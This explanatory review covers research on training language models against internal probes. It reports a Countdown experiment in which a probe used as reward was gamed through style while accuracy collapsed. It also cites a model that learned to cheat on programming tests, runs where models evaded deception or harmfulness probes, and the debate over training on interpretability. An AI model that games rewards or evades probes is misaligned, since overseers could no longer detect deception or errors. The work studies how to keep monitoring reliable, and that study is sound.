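The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that uses each of three or four numbers once to reach a target. For the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A program can check any equation exactly, so the students could measure the probe's accuracy throughout training. For the first 100 steps, they used the program's results as the reward and trained the model with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

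They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 406 new problems. Among solutions to the same problem, the AUROC averaged 0.93, so the probe did more than separate easy problems from hard ones. A probe on the earlier model reached only about 0.91, so training on checked answers had made correctness easier to detect from the hidden state.

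The table shows accuracy for different uses of the probe. The comparison is the model's ordinary answer in the first two rows, the model before probe training in the next two, and training on the checker alone in the last two:

| Use of the probe | Comparison | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 16 solutions | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| Choosing among several answers within one solution | 57.4% | 66.1% |
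| Sole reward, starting from the checker-trained model | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Sole reward, starting from the earlier model | 29.0% | 7.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the checker's score | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Choosing which solutions to train on | 58.3% | 59.8% |

Using the probe to choose among 16 solutions added 12.1 points, although a majority vote might have captured part of that gain. Using the same probe as the sole reward severely reduced accuracy. Yeung and Ramaswamy report losses of 25 and 22 points, but these figures come from different measurements. The 25-point loss is the drop in accuracy logged during training, from 57% to 32%. That run lost 31 points on the separate test in the table, which marks the first answer in each solution. The 22-point loss was measured on that test.

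In the run that started from the checker-trained model, accuracy held up for about 20 steps while the probe's score rose. By step 60, accuracy had fallen to 39% and the average score had reached 0.95, on its way to a final 0.99. In the run from the earlier model, accuracy fell almost at once, perhaps because the students had fitted the probe to a different version of the model. Accuracy also fell as the reward rose in the experiments with confidence rewards, but that signal was much weaker to begin with.

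To find out what the model had learned, the students counted stock phrases and layout features typical of careful reasoning. In the checker-trained model, solutions with more of these features were somewhat more likely to be correct (correlation 0.32). After one of the probe-reward runs, every solution had at least three of them, compared with 15% for the checker-trained model, and the correlation had fallen to 0.03. This fits the explanation that the probe had partly learned to recognise style. But the run had started from the earlier model, so some of the difference in style may predate the run. The students suggest training the probe on solutions rewritten in a uniform style, but they did not try this.

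### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that high probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the probed property. Yeung and Ramaswamy used steering to test whether it does. They pushed the hidden state at the end of the reasoning along the probe's direction, then let the model write its answer. For comparison, they made equally large pushes in random directions.

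They repeated the test on the checker-trained model after probe-reward training. As a control, they also pushed that model along a different direction that went with correctness but had played no part in the reward. The figures are differences in accuracy from the random pushes, in percentage points:

| Strength of the push | Probe direction, before | Probe direction, after | Control direction, after |
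|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.2 | +4.1 | −1.6 |
| 1.0 | +2.1 | +8.3 | −1.5 |
| 2.0 | −3.1 | −5.2 | 0.0 |

Before training, pushing along the probe's direction did not clearly help. This isn't very surprising, because the model had already written its reasoning and the push couldn't redo the arithmetic. After training, the push gave +8.3, and the students conclude that training had turned a direction the model didn't use into one that partly controlled its answers.

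The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The 8.3-point gap is between accuracies of 25.3% and 17.0%, but the model scored 23.7% with no push, so most of the gap comes from the random push lowering accuracy. Each test also used only about 100 unfinished solutions. In the control test, the same model scored 27.8% with no push, so its accuracy varied by about 4 points between tests even without steering.

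### Solutions that drift away from the right answer

The small model often wrote several answers in one solution, and 490 solutions began with a correct equation but ended with a wrong one. Yeung and Ramaswamy used these to test whether the hidden states still represented the correct answer after the model had switched to a wrong one. They trained another probe on the hidden states at the start of each answer. The probe's scores averaged 0.86 for the correct first answers and 0.15 for the wrong last ones. In solutions whose first and last answers were both wrong, the last answer averaged 0.09. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the hidden states had shifted to the wrong answer and preserved no signal of the correct one.

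However, this probe predicts whether the answer about to appear is correct, so an accurate probe should give a low score before a wrong answer. Finding a hidden correct answer would require looking for the earlier equation itself, for example by testing whether the hidden states still favour it over the new one. The low score may even mean that the hidden states indicated an error and the model wrote the equation anyway. Choosing the answer with a good probe score recovered most of the lost accuracy (first table, second row).

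The students repeated only some of the project with a 1.5B model. The probe's AUROC was 0.97, and choosing among 16 solutions added 8.6 points. They did not repeat the probe-reward training or the steering tests, and they couldn't repeat the drift analysis because fewer than 0.1% of the larger model's solutions contained more than one answer. The collapse has therefore been shown only for one 0.5B model, one kind of puzzle and one training algorithm.

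### Protecting the signal during training

One protection is to score the policy's text with a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did. The Stanford project also ran its probe on a separate copy, but reloaded that copy from the latest version of the model each round, so the scorer changed along with the policy. A permanently frozen copy might have slowed the collapse, but it would still have scored text written by the policy, so a change in style could still have raised the reward.

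Another protection is to keep the policy close to the original model. The Stanford runs used a drift penalty with a weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, and a stronger penalty might have helped. But drift is a poor predictor of lost accuracy. One run had lost 11 points when its drift measured 0.15, while the other had lost only 4 points at 0.23.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences. It cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true quality fell once drift passed a certain point, while the reward kept rising. If the permitted drift exceeds that point, both the reward and the drift look normal to the trainer, and only an outside evaluation reveals the decline.

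Training with lie detectors has produced honest models under some conditions but not others. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that honesty is more likely when the detector is accurate and the trained model stays close to a trusted model.

The trainer can also limit how much of the reward depends on the signal. The Stanford students multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, which is 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 otherwise. A wrong equation with a probe score of 0.99 earns at most 0.099, while a correct one with a score of 0.30 earns 0.30. A correct equation can earn less than a wrong one only if its probe score is below about 0.1.

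With this reward, accuracy did not collapse and was 2.8 points higher than after training on the checker alone, but the difference was not statistically clear when the students counted each problem only once. Multiplication still rewards style among correct answers, because those with higher probe scores get a larger reward.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a similar rule, that extra rewards should count only when the answer is correct. It describes a model that earned separate rewards for correct answers and for desirable behaviours. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide argues that adjusting the reward weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere.

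This protection requires knowing the correct answer to every training question, which a label-free reward is supposed to avoid. Without a checker, a trainer could give the internal signal a small weight alongside other scores, such as usefulness. But a small weight doesn't limit the signal's influence in GRPO groups where the other scores tie.

The students also tried using the probe less directly. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, the probe selected four, and training used the checker's verdicts on those four. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but again the gain was not statistically clear. The number of answers per solution fell by half, so the probe still influenced the model's style.

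They propose a further design in which the probe supplies only the baseline. For a group of $G$ solutions, the advantage would be

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j$$

where $r_i$ is the checker's score for solution $i$ and $v_j$ is the probe's score for each of the others. The probe would then affect how noisy the updates are, but not which answers they favour on average. The students wrote the code for this but did not run the experiment, and it too depends on a checker.

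### Fresh probes and outside checks

None of these measures guarantees that the signal still works, so a trainer has to test it with something that played no part in training. This could be probes set aside beforehand or new probes trained on the finished model's answers.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did both. Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and either a text classifier or a set of probes picked the least and most toxic reply. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Before training, 23% of its replies were toxic:

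| What ranked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of probes set aside | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Surprisingly, toxicity was harder to read from the hidden states after training with the text classifier than after training with probes. So a drop in a probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the model was trained on a probe. The toxicity rates come from only 100 test comments, and each version of training ran only once, so the exact order of the versions could change if the experiment were repeated. Toxicity is also an easier case than factual errors because it is usually visible in the text.

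Wehner and Fritz also tried a form of training that can change the hidden states directly. They added the probe's score to the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

Here, unlike in GRPO, training can lower the loss by changing the hidden state $h$ itself. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, slightly below the 0.97 they had without the penalty, while new probes reached 0.96 to 0.97. But the penalty reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%.

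*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found a larger gap between the training signal and the model's behaviour. With a fixed probe, the training loss could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. Continuously updating the probes reduced both harmful and dishonest behaviour. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards, though the paper leaves open whether this would last under stronger training.

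Probes can also deteriorate when training doesn't use them. The July 2026 review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on programming tests. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on examples from the same task had an AUROC of 1.00, so the information was still there, but finding it required labelled examples from that task.

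Even a new probe fitted after training may work less well than one fitted before it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on tasks such as judging who wrote a text, and fitted separate probes to each version. In four of six model families, the post-trained version's probes worked less well on at least one set of texts when they read the last position before the answer. The performance of probes that read the text itself changed little. A factuality probe that reads the final token may therefore need rechecking after any substantial training.

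A layer-agreement score has no probe to refit, so the equivalent test is to collect new answers from the trained model, have a person fact-check them, and measure whether agreement still ranks true answers above false ones. The model's accuracy also has to be measured separately, because it could fall while the score's AUROC stayed the same. Repeatedly using the same questions to choose the best version of the model gradually makes those questions a target too, so some should stay unused until the end.

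### The dispute over training on internals

Researchers disagree about whether models should be trained on internal signals at all. The dispute is more about AI safety than factual accuracy, because people may one day rely on hidden states to tell whether a model is deceiving them. It intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, described plans to guide training with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

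The critics' argument predates Goodfire's plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output. Their argument has three premises: any available detector is imperfect, training on it makes it less reliable, and people need a working detector more than they need whatever improvement the training brings.

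Satya Benson's *Goodfire and training on interpretability* applied this argument to Goodfire. One reply said that selecting what a model learns would be safe only if people could correctly interpret every part of it, and that otherwise the pressure would shift to the parts they don't understand.

Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research without endorsing its use in the most advanced models. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, starts from the premise that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. He also expects some goals to be easier to specify through internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being tested.

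Nanda also questions how much developers would lose by training a model on a probe. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector or consider interpretability a proven way to audit models. If one kind of probe stops working, he argues, another tool may still work. He worries more about training on probes that developers regularly retrain, because this could eventually produce a model whose representations no probe can read.

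Some commenters challenged Nanda's comparison between training on outputs and training on internals. They argued that if training on outputs hides a problem, researchers can still check the written reasoning and then the hidden states, but they have nothing further back to check if training on hidden states hides it. One critic also feared that AI companies would adopt any useful method unless someone had proved it harmful. Nanda thought the engineering work would delay adoption, but another commenter estimated that the changes would take a few days.

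In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the critics' conclusion for straightforward training of language models, but defends a different design based on the human brain. He argues that the brain's reward system must respond to a person's beliefs, because people can feel bad on hearing that a distant friend is suffering. He thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that triggered it.

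Byrnes says language models have no such separation. He also concedes that the brain's version is not fully reliable, since a reward could still reinforce bad behaviour that happened to escape detection. He is therefore defending a research direction, and his defence depends on someone building an AI system with the right structure.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The testing tools could be slower and more thorough, because developers would need them only before release. The company admits that such solutions are still hypothetical and that tools sharing an assumption about how models represent information could fail together. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly argues that developers should not rule out training on any measure in advance, provided they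 keep some sufficiently different measures out of training.

### Which premises the experiments test

The Stanford project directly supports the critics' premise that training a model on a detector makes the detector less reliable. Its nearly perfect probe became useless as a guide to accuracy after training. The fixed probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also became less reliable. But Prasad and colleagues reduced errors with probes that still worked on the trained model. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* also cites an experiment in which a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating on programming problems in every run, although in a minority of runs the model showed signs of evading the probe.

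There is less evidence for the stronger claim that training on a model's internals destroys the means of inspecting it. New probes still worked in the experiments on toxicity, harmfulness and dishonesty, which supports Nanda's view that losing one probe need not mean losing them all. Continuously updated probes also worked, which counts against his particular worry about retraining, but only for the amount of training in that study. The Stanford students' result shows that one signal failed, but they reported no test of new probes after the collapse, so it doesn't establish that correctness had become unreadable.

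No experiment here tests Byrnes's proposal, because none uses a model with separate beliefs and desires. Using a frozen copy resembles the proposal in one respect, since the reward can't change the hidden states that the scorer reads. But the policy's own hidden states, which are the ones people would want to inspect, can still change. The experiments also can't settle how companies would use a successful method, or how much anyone should rely on interpretability to audit future models.

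The critics' case is weaker for a reward aimed only at factual accuracy. A deceptive motive may not show in the output, but anyone can check a claim about Australia's capital in an atlas, even if every probe has failed. Training on a factuality signal might still weaken the probes people use to look for deception, and fact-checking would not reveal that.
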